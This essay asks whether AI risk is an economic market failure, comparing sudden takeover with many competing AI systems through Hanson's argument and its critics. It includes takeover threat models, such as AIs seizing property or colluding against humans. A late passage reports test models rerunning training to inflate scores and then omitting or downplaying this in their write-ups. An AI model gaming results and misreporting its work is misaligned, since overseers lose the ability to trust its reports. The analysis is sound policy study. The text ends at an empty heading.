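# Is AI Risk a Market Failure? Sudden Superintelligence and Many Competing AI Systems Compared

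## What counts as a market failure

A market failure occurs when voluntary trade fails to achieve a possible gain for everyone. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether the risk from advanced AI is one. The risk is that people lose control of AI systems, at worst in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Much of the disagreement depends on how such systems arrive. In the sudden-takeover case, often called "foom", a small team's AI improves so fast that within months it outmatches the rest of the world combined. In the many-systems case, many organisations run many AI systems of similar ability, which compete under law and property rights. The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that outsiders have a special reason to worry mainly in the sudden-takeover case. He wrote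 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that when managers slip out of their owners' control today, "we don't see much of an externality". Others think there are several. Judging between these views requires knowing how economists define "externality" and "market failure", since both terms are narrower than everyday use suggests.

### The first welfare theorem

Most economists presume that a market works unless someone can give a specific reason why it doesn't. The University of Wisconsin lecture notes *Why do economists like markets?* describe a colleague of the lecturer's who responds to every proposed regulation by asking "where's the market failure?"

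That presumption rests largely on a mathematical result, the first welfare theorem. If everything people care about has a market and a price, buyers and sellers take those prices as given, and supply equals demand for every good, then the outcome is Pareto efficient. This means that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

The proof starts by supposing that some other feasible arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who gains must be unable to afford their new bundle of goods at current prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, provided that people always want a little more of something. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more at current prices than everything the economy now yields. But firms already choose whatever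 production is worth most at those prices, so no feasible output can be worth more, and the supposed improvement is impossible.

Each assumption does some work in that argument, and a different kind of failure can follow when it breaks:

- Markets must be complete. "They would have bought it already" only holds if they could have bought it. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, pointed out that no markets exist for many kinds of risk or for most future transactions. Where a market is missing, the people who would have traded in it never do, and their gain goes unrealised.
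- Everyone must take prices as given. A monopolist sets its own price above cost, and loses customers who would have paid more than the good cost to make. Those lost sales are the failure.
- Property must be secure. Textbooks often leave this off the list, because the model contains no thieves: people get goods only by paying for them. The economist Eric Rasmusen puts it first in the textbook chapter *Market Failure* (2020), with the example of a bottle of whisky. A buyer who can easily steal the bottle will steal it even if the seller values it more, and both of them waste effort, one on preventing theft and the other on getting round the precautions.
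- There must be no externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the decider neither pays nor is paid for. Markets tend to produce too much of whatever does such harm and too little of whatever brings such benefits. Arrow treats externalities as a special case of missing markets, since the trouble with dirty air is that nobody can buy or sell the right to clean air.
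- People must have full information where it matters. The qualification is important. The American economy of 1900 did not suffer a market failure because nobody knew how to build a personal computer, as Rasmusen remarks. The damage comes when one side of a trade knows more than the other.

Arrow's example of unequal knowledge is an insurer that cannot tell customers with long life expectancies from customers with short ones. It charges everyone the same rate, lower-risk customers buy less cover, the insurer's losses exceed its forecast, and the rate goes up. Arrow notes that the result would be efficient if the customers knew as little as the insurer. A similar problem arises in employment. An owner (the "principal") cannot see everything that a manager (the "agent") knows and does. The manager may therefore be able to extract an agency rent, which is the amount earned above the manager's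 next best offer only because of what the owner can't see.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for efficiency, but the proof doesn't show that they are necessary. Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) therefore warns against inferring that all real markets fail because none meets all the conditions, an inference it describes as common. In the argument about AI, it isn't enough to observe that the industry has few sellers and that its customers understand the product poorly. Someone who alleges a market failure has to point to a gain that people could have had and didn't get.

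### A bakery and its neighbours

Suppose a bakery starts its mixers at four in the morning. Ten households live within earshot, and each would pay $50 a month to sleep through the night, so the noise costs them $500 a month in total. Quieter mixers would cost the bakery $300 a month. If the bakery keeps the old mixers anyway, the noise is an externality and the market has failed, because the bakery and its neighbours miss out on a gain of $200 a month that they could have shared.

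An externality is a market failure only when the benefit of removing or reducing it exceeds the cost. If quieter mixers instead cost $700 a month, the noise would tire the neighbours just as much and would still be an externality, but the market would not have failed. The households would pay at most $500 for quiet, and the bakery would refuse that offer.

The traditional remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou. It charges the decision-maker an amount equal to the harm the decision does to everyone else. A tax of $500 a month on the noise would lead the bakery to buy the $300 mixers. If quieter mixers cost $700, the bakery would pay the tax and stay noisy, which is also the efficient result. Economists say that such a tax internalises the externality, because the decision-maker now bears the cost. A court could get the same effect by making the bakery pay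 $500 in damages, unless the bakery were judgment-proof (too poor to pay).

These taxes have a technical problem that matters more for catastrophic harms than for noise. The tax should equal the damage from one more unit of the harmful activity. But once the bakery is so loud that all ten families have moved out, extra noise hurts nobody. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, applies this point, which goes back to the economist David Starrett, to pollution that has reached lethal levels, beyond which more pollution does no further damage. A tax equal to the damage from one more unit would then be zero just where the total damage is greatest.

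Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, attacked Pigou's approach from a different direction, arguing that harms of this kind are reciprocal. The bakery's noise keeps the neighbours awake only because they sleep nearby, and protecting them harms the bakery. The useful question is which harm is more serious and who can avoid it at the lowest cost. Suppose each of the ten households could fit soundproof windows for $15 a month, or $150 in total. The $500 tax would still lead the bakery to spend $300 on mixers, even though the windows would solve the problem for half as much.

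A Coasean bargain, a private deal that removes the externality, would lead to the cheap solution. In the version without the windows, suppose the law gives the households a right to quiet. The bakery would then buy the mixers for $300 rather than pay the neighbours at least $500 to put up with the noise. Suppose instead that the law gives the bakery a right to make noise. The households can offer it anything between $300 and $500 to change the mixers, and it does better by accepting. The mixers change under either rule, and the law only settles who pays. Coase drew the lesson from a similar real dispute, the English case of *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), in which a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall of a confectioner who had been using a mortar and pestle for more than 60 years. The doctor won an injunction. Coase argued that the two could still have bargained their way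 to whichever use of the premises was worth more, as long as bargaining cost nothing.

But bargaining isn't free, and Coase calls the assumption that it is "very unrealistic". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write down the agreement, and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than $200 a month, the deal isn't worth making, and whether the households can sleep then depends on whether the law gives them a right to quiet.

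A second obstacle is that quiet is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can withhold it from those who don't pay. Each household benefits whether or not it contributes, so each does best by claiming to sleep soundly and letting the others pay. If five of the ten do this, the remaining five can raise at most $250 and the bakery keeps its old mixers. Ten neighbours who know each other might overcome this problem, but a million strangers almost certainly wouldn't.

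In a common-pool problem, unlike with a public good, one person's use leaves less for everyone else. For example, nobody can keep drivers out of the free parking outside the bakery, but each van that parks there leaves one less space for others, and drivers have no reason to take that into account. This does no harm while spaces are plentiful. Rasmusen describes a man in Covina, California, who kept five unregistered cars in his driveway and 43 more on the surrounding streets, which made his neighbours want someone to define property rights in parking.

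Economists call an effect on others that works only through prices a pecuniary externality, and it usually isn't a market failure. Suppose a bakery makes a loaf for $4 and sells it for $5, and a rival opens across the road that makes one for $3 and sells it for $3.50. For each loaf a customer buys from the newcomer instead, the old bakery loses $1, the customer gains $1.50 and the newcomer gains 50 cents. The total rises by $1, which is the saving in production cost. In standard theory, the old bakery's loss is a normal part of competition. The exception is an economy whose markets are incomplete or have frictions. The old baker probably can't buy insurance against a better competitor, for instance, and where people can't insure against price changes, a policy that shifts prices can in principle leave everyone better off. That case needs a separate argument, though, and it isn't enough to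 say that AI will ruin some firms or cut some wages.

### Bad outcomes, failed markets and reasons to intervene

People who argue about AI often conflate three claims: that an outcome would be bad, that the market has failed, and that the government should act. None of these claims automatically implies another.

Hammond gives an example of a terrible outcome without a market failure, in which a dictator consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. If nothing could make the dictator better off, and no slave could gain unless someone else lost, the arrangement is Pareto efficient. Even starvation can be efficient if it can only be relieved at the expense of people who would have survived anyway. By the same test, an AI economy in which a few owners had nearly everything and everyone else had nearly nothing might contain no market failure. That would not justify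 such an economy, because efficiency guarantees so little. Objections to it are about distribution, and a government can act on them through taxes and transfers even if there is no market failure.

A market failure can be real and still give the government no good reason to act. In the bakery example, the households can't organise, so the $200 a month is lost. The city could ban noisy mixers, but checking on the bakery would cost it $250 a month, more than the ban would recover. A general rule might do even worse, because it would also make a second bakery, which stands among empty warehouses, spend $300 on quiet mixers that benefit no one. Coase thought that the costs of regulation would commonly exceed the gains, and that regulators are fallible, subject to political pressure and free from competition. Hammond would go further and not call a market "inefficient" until someone can describe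 an alternative system that does better after its own costs are counted. That is a sensible standard for policy, but it combines the question of whether a market has failed with the question of whether a remedy would help. Keeping the two separate makes it easier to see where people disagree about AI.

Coase also allows that regulation can improve on the market, and thinks this especially likely when a harm affects many people, because private bargaining is then so expensive. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The state isn't the only alternative to the market, either. A single owner can buy both the bakery and the houses and weigh the noise against the rents. Arrow adds that social norms, such as professional ethics, can make people trustworthy where no contract could. Delay is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence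 dilemma" in which early action on AI can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

For AI, then, much depends on whether one system suddenly outgrows the rest of the world or many systems of similar ability compete. When a developer loses control of a system, does the developer bear the loss, or do strangers? Does competition push developers to take more risk than they would if they could all agree on a pace? Do AI agents act against their owners' interests, and if so, does anyone else bear the loss? Can many systems, each doing what its owner wants, jointly cause a harm that no single owner has reason to prevent? Would property rights hold against systems that could take what they now have to buy? If there is a market failure, can liability or regulation correct it for less than the failure costs?

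## The argument that only a sudden takeover is a market failure

Hanson's claim that outsiders should worry mainly about a sudden takeover goes back to at least 2017. In his main posts on the subject, he writes about externalities, liability and competition but doesn't use the phrase "market failure". In 2017 he asked what reason there was for "society, as opposed to particular projects" to be concerned. Economists ask the same question to find out whether a decision-maker bears the costs of a decision, so "market failure" is a fair label for his point. It is slightly stronger than his own words, because not every externality is a market failure.

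### Firms, armies and AI systems

Hanson's main evidence is that people already control organisations fairly well. Large firms, cities and nations are much more powerful than any individual, and in his view smarter too, yet they mostly stay under control and none has destroyed the world. Anyone who sets one up should worry about losing control of it, because they could lose their investment and face lawsuits and retaliation. Hanson thinks this is why the rest of us needn't pay much attention to how other people run their organisations.

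Outsiders can restrain an organisation without approving its actions in advance or understanding its motives. People it hurts can sue it, its owners and its managers, or stop dealing with it. Other people may punish it for breaking social norms, and their associates reward them for doing so. Political coalitions can exclude it and turn government policy against it. Hanson asked why law, competition, norms and politics couldn't continue to restrain organisations when they use AI.

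In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers a taxi firm that hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to where passengers are waiting, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that runs the whole firm and ignores its investors is a harder case, and so is one that runs an army and ignores the government. Investors or governments might cut off some supplies, but Hanson concedes that the AI could do substantial damage before it ran out. He compares these cases to coups, which the world has long experience handling. He also writes that he is "not especially threatened" by other people losing control of their firms.

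He made a similar point in the comments on his 2017 post, after another reader called every existential risk a tragedy of the commons. Hanson wrote that whoever deploys an AI and loses control of it "directly loses value, that is not a common pool problem". On his account, the developer loses something of their own rather than using up a shared resource.

In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson (2023) roughly estimates the size of the problem from the rents that leaders extract from their positions, which he takes as an indication of how badly owners control organisations today. People may find AI managers harder to control than human ones, because the AIs would be faster, more competent and culturally more distant. But he thinks even two or four times today's rents would be tolerable. If managers now took 5% of what a firm earns, a fourfold increase would still leave the owners with 80%, in an economy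 that Hanson expects might double every few months instead of every 15 years. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but if each were only a small part of the world, humans as a whole would do fine.

This analogy works better for firms than for armies. The neighbours of a nuclear-armed state care a lot about who controls its weapons, and liability insurance would do little to reassure them. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), the writer Liron Shapira objected more broadly that we can learn very little about controlling something far more intelligent than any human or organisation from the fact that controlling a group of humans is manageable. Hanson replied that Shapira was assuming a single dominant AI, which could exist only after a foom, so its intelligence couldn't explain why its owners had failed to notice and control its early growth.

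That is a good reply to a story about one dominant system, but a weaker one if many AIs become much more capable than people at about the same rate. Although no AI would dominate the others, they might all outmatch the boards, courts and voters that keep today's organisations under control.

### The four premises

Hanson doesn't set out his argument as a list of premises, but between them the posts rely on four:

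1. The owner bears most of the loss when an AI system escapes control.
2. Liability and insurance cover the losses that fall on bystanders.
3. No single system outmatches all the others.
4. Property rights persist, so that AIs and their owners have to buy what they want and can't simply take it.

If all four are true, a loss of control leaves few uncompensated victims, and outsiders can leave the matter to the owner.

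Hanson argues for them most fully in a Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best AIs in each area have similarly able competitors. When an AI misbehaves, its maker and its customers suffer most of the harm, so both have a reason to test and monitor it. (Customers are parties to the trade, so as long as they understand the risk, their losses affect what they are willing to pay.) Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He therefore accepts that AI could cause externalities in the many-systems case, but thinks an ordinary remedy would deal with them.

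On property, he points out that most working adults could in principle try to kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks fear of legal punishment and social disapproval stops them more than kindness does. Anyone planning such a grab should also fear that it would make the next one easier, and that they could be among its victims. If this is right, AIs could respect property without sharing human morals.

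In *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), the economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended Hanson's essay as "common sense throughout!" The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Hanson's starting point. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as something like a separate species.

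The argument depends heavily on the owner's own loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm would lose $10 billion if its AI escaped control, and strangers would lose $1 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of an escape by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the firm and $110 million to the firm and strangers combined. If the precaution costs $60 million, the firm will buy it even if nobody can sue. If it costs $105 million, the firm will buy it only if it would otherwise have to compensate the strangers. Because the firm has so much at stake, liability changes its decision only if the precaution costs between $100 million and $110 million.

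### What a sudden takeover changes

In Hanson's account, a foom begins when a small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI. The improved system helps the team find several more improvements, while other teams advance much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world, including other AIs, at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter. Hanson compares the team's advantage to that of the first people to build an atomic bomb, if they had also had enough resources to take over the world with it.

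In a sudden takeover, one system outmatches all the others by definition, so the premise about rivals fails. The premises about liability and property fail too. A court can make a firm pay damages only while the state is stronger than whatever the firm has built. An insurer can pay claims only out of assets that the AI hasn't taken. Property rights offer little protection against a system that can seize assets and stop anyone from taking them back.

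The owner still loses everything, but so does everyone else. In the example above, the firm would still lose $10 billion, so it would pay at most $100 million for a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk (leaving aside how much its managers value their own lives). To the rest of the world, the same reduction would be worth about one per cent of everything it has. The firm would turn down the $105 million precaution, even though other people would pay many times that amount for it. This is an externality by Hanson's own standard, and it is also a market failure.

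Hanson more or less agrees. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he called the case for early safety work "perfectly plausible" given the foom scenario. But he rejects that scenario, and in 2023 he put its probability at "much less than one percent". He argues that the team building the system would have to keep rivals from using its key innovation, and that the system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. The system would also need its own goals, which would have to change radically without its owners noticing in time.

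But this shows only that a sudden takeover is sufficient for a large externality. To show that it is necessary, Hanson needs all four premises to hold whenever there are many systems, and some of those premises could fail without a sudden takeover. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2019) replied to Hanson's 2017 post in *Some Disjunctive Reasons for Urgency on AI Risk*, arguing that property rights probably won't survive large differences in capability between humans and AIs. On that view, property rights would be about as likely to fail if all AIs pulled ahead of humans as if only one did.

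Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios about the future of AI, described one way this could happen in a forum discussion of Hanson's 2022 post, *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*. AIs with different goals could form a coalition against humans, much as the European powers divided up other continents while constantly fighting each other. Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against us. Humans may have ganged up on horses, he said, but horses didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society as servants.

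Kokotajlo responded by imagining an island, Atlantis, with the technology of ancient Greece. Cliffs protect its whole coast, so nobody can land without permission. From 1500 the Atlanteans bring in European slaves, servants and craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the entire economy. The change was gradual and the Europeans arrived on the Atlanteans' terms, yet Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would have been foolish to feel safe.

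I find the story persuasive on one point, which is that gradual change and a subordinate start don't guarantee anything.

 The story also takes for granted that the Europeans would side with each other against the Atlanteans, and Hanson doubts exactly this about AIs.

### Value drift and later generations

In August 2017 Hanson ran a Twitter poll that offered three reasons for treating AI risk as a priority. One AI might take over the world, the default future might have bad values ("value drift"), or property rights might fail ("collapse"). He listed collapse, which is the failure of his own fourth premise, separately from foom, so he knew that some people worried about it on its own. In the post itself, however, he named only two main reasons for society to be concerned: foom, and an ambition for the present generation to tightly control all future ones.

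He has little sympathy for that ambition, because each generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, even though the old can save for a comfortable retirement. In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that descendants have consistently changed their values against their ancestors' wishes and become strong enough to win most conflicts with them. He regards AIs as our descendants and expects the same of them. The living would need unprecedented powers over their descendants to prevent this.

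In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) turned this into an objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out the same day. In his paraphrase, they argue that training reveals little about what an AI will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson thinks this reasoning proves too much, because it would also apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed. Some people told him that AIs might change faster. He replied that human culture also changes fast, and that he wasn't sure why speed measured in clock time should matter.

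Value drift could still be an externality despite these arguments. People alive today care what the future will be like but can't buy much influence over it in any market. That was equally true a thousand years ago, but a problem can be old and still be an externality. Hanson's stronger point is that the problem is very hard and "not obviously worth solving". If it isn't worth solving, there is no market failure even if there is an external cost. His comparison with retirement also depends on secure property, because retired people live comfortably only as long as the young respect their savings.

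### Who has to name the externality

Hanson ends the 2022 post by asking what he is missing, which leaves it to people worried about AI to explain what is special about it. Economists usually assign the burden of proof this way, but the presumption in favour of markets can't settle this dispute by itself, because it assumes, among other things, that property is secure, and the dispute is partly about whether property would stay secure.

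A risk can be an externality even if the harm is not certain to happen. A commenter on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* observed that AI work creates an externality "at least in expectation". A developer who exposes strangers to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, without getting their consent or paying them, creates an externality even if they all survive.

Each side accuses the other of avoiding its share of the burden of proof. Kokotajlo complained that Hanson offers his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk. Hanson told Shapira that it's hard to take a doomsday scenario seriously when it requires many unlikely assumptions and its only support is that it's logically possible. Shapira answered that a historical trend can't overrule knowledge of how a particular thing works. For example, nobody would use past rates of economic growth to predict whether a 100-megaton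 bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth.

To divide the burden of proof fairly, critics should describe how outsiders could lose without compensation and give some reason to think this is likely enough to matter. Hanson should then explain why the relevant premise holds for AI. The good record of earlier technologies is some evidence that it does, but that evidence is weakest for machines that could replace the people who enforce the rules.

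### Whether waiting follows

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that work on AI control should wait, because the premises are about who bears the loss, not when to act. An owner who would bear all of a future loss may still have good reason to start preventing it today. There may also be nothing useful that anyone can do yet about a very large externality.

Hanson supplies the missing premises in his conversation with AI Impacts. He argues that people will know more about AI later, that resources saved now will have grown by then, and that problems will become visible before it is too late to solve them. He asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. A foom would be an exception because it might come without warning. If AI arrived in a single jump after an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving next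 year might be 0.5%, which he agrees would be high enough to justify doing something. If progress comes in many small steps and we are far from the end, the chance for next year is much lower.

The gains from waiting could be large. Suppose that a dollar saved today becomes two dollars by the time concrete problems appear, and that each of those dollars then buys three times as much useful research. Waiting then yields six times as much research, or 4.5 times as much on average if there is a one-in-four chance that disaster comes first. But the savings are worthless if disaster does come first, and if it doesn't, many others will probably be funding the work too. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argued on similar grounds that today's funds should go to the scenario without warning, because more reluctant funders can handle the other one later.

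Wei Dai also doubted that money saved now could buy much later, because qualified researchers were the scarce input, and people don't create more of them by putting off their own research. Hanson thought that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources devoted to them, not the time. Other commenters disagreed, and one argued that 50 mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein. Delay may also be risky. Wei Dai thought that if the first human-level AIs didn't share human values, safer ones might never catch up, because AIs with those values built in cost more to design and run.

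Hanson's 2019 case for waiting also relied heavily on his belief that human-level AI was far off. He told Wei Dai that it wasn't "remotely close", and said he would happily bet against a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. AI progress since then has made that confidence much harder to defend. In *AI Risk, Again* he added that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would have broad abilities, improve themselves and act on hidden intentions. That point applies less well to the AI agents of 2026 than it did to the chatbots of early 2023.

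He does have a reason to fear acting too early. He blames regulation inspired by nuclear nightmares for keeping nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for 70 years, and worries that fear could essentially halt AI as well. This is a serious concern, but it is mainly a reason to avoid heavy restrictions, and much less a reason to avoid paying more people to study how to control AI. By contrast, the economist Roger Myerson says in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that we must try to understand AI's possible effects now, because we might otherwise discover the harm only when it is too late to avert.

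Much therefore depends on whether the warning signs would be visible. When Shapira's commenters argued that developers might not notice a dangerous system, Hanson answered that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. One commenter replied that an AI planning a takeover would be unlikely to drive customers away before it was ready. Hanson has also suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress. That would help show how useful AI has become to its owners, but not whether they control it.

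## Which of the two cases the evidence supports

As of December 2026, the AI industry fits neither case well. Only three or four companies build the most capable models, far fewer than the "many organisations" Hanson has in mind. But their models are similar in capability, and none outmatches its rivals, let alone the rest of the world. Whether this lasts depends on how concentrated the industry becomes and how suddenly one developer could pull ahead.

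### The gaps between developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the most capable models, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, would perhaps add Elon Musk's xAI. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about seven weeks earlier.

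Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has varied since 2024 without a clear trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag can be longer for particular abilities, such as cybersecurity, which would matter a lot in a takeover. Barry finds a gap of more than half a year there in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

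All these figures compare public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

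Unreleased models aren't always a huge step forward. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data, though it was a smaller improvement than the company's previous big jump. Still, the published gaps probably understate the real ones. If the leading companies stop releasing their best models, outsiders will also find it much harder to tell whether one of them is pulling ahead.

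### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any division of the market's output into Q₁ and Q₂, where C(Q) is the cost of producing Q. Railways are the classic example, because a second track alongside the first costs a lot and adds little. AI has some features of a natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap. A popular model might also collect more data from its users, which would improve it and attract still more users.

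Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, think that neither effect will produce a monopoly, mainly because companies that fall behind can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million, not counting the cost of the research behind it.

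Followers would have an advantage even if training costs stopped falling, because capabilities grow slowly with computing power ("compute"). Performance follows a power law, and doubling it takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If, for illustration, performance rose with the tenth root of compute, doubling it would take about 1,000 times as much compute, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would still get 79% of the leader's performance.

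Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matter less than they used to. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning. A model practises on problems in virtual environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct answers. Engineers build these environments, so a company doesn't need a huge number of users to get good ones. The market also has room for several firms, because it is large compared with the cost of training. In a rough example based on OpenAI, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running costs, and takes in more than $10 billion in revenue.

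The industry's history supports them. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the newly invented architecture behind today's language models, yet two start-ups overtook it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the best open models could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

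The main evidence on the other side comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the two companies earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid everyone for scarce compute. He adds that the leaders would also benefit from AIs that keep learning from their work or that improve themselves. Learning from work would partly restore the advantage of having many users, which Goldstein and Salib think has faded.

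I think Goldstein and Salib are probably right that AI isn't a natural monopoly, but that reassures me more about prices than about a takeover. A firm that is six months behind can compete for customers and stop the leader from charging whatever it likes. Whether the same firm could help restrain the leader's AI depends on how much the leader can gain in six months.

### Many small steps

Hanson doesn't expect anyone to gain much in that time. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he distinguished "lumpy" progress, which comes in a few large jumps, from progress that comes in many small steps. One team could get far ahead with a single discovery only if progress were very lumpy, and Hanson argued that innovation usually isn't.

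Hanson's most concrete measure is citations. The most-cited papers in a field get a fairly small share of its citations, and the pattern looks much the same in every field. If a few breakthroughs accounted for most of the progress, one might expect a few papers to collect most of the citations. His other example is locomotives. The speed and energy efficiency of the best one available have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps were a small part of the overall gain. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a big jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

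Citations are an imperfect measure because they show how often researchers referred to an idea, not how much it improved anything. A bigger problem is that small steps can add up to a sudden change if they come quickly enough. Hanson's evidence comes from periods when humans did the research and much of it was public. A company whose AIs secretly made thousands of small improvements could build a large lead without a breakthrough.

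Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought the AI boom at the time resembled earlier ones, when impressive demonstrations had also excited people, and that experienced researchers knew how much remained to be done.

That forecast has held up poorly. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The claim about lumpiness has held up better than the timing. Although the whole progression took about three years, AI passed through school competitions, the Olympiad and lesser open problems before it reached the famous ones, and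 both OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level.

### AI that does AI research

People who expect a much faster change usually argue that AI could take over AI research. Better AIs would then build the next ones faster, and so on. This loop has already started to some extent.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

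These numbers are quite uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks too.

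Doubling the pace falls far short of a foom, which would probably require AIs to do the research without much human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether they can. The researchers chose a recent training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They picked two models that had not been trained on the paper about it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a new training method that beat a strong existing baseline, and the researchers compared its gain over the baseline with that of the human-invented method.

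On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain that humans did. Its method slowed training, however, and the researchers put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this and excluding disallowed tricks. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from applying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models also reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. People would have to check such research line by line, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

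Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither fully matched the original result, so carrying out an idea was still hard for them even when they didn't have to come up with it.

Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's finding because METR measured how fast people and AIs work together, while Epoch AI measured what AIs can do alone. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's pace even if humans still supply the best ideas. Epoch AI also compared the models with only one human method, and its results provide little evidence about the unreleased models.

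There are early signs of more independent work. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training after a fairly vague instruction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

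### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

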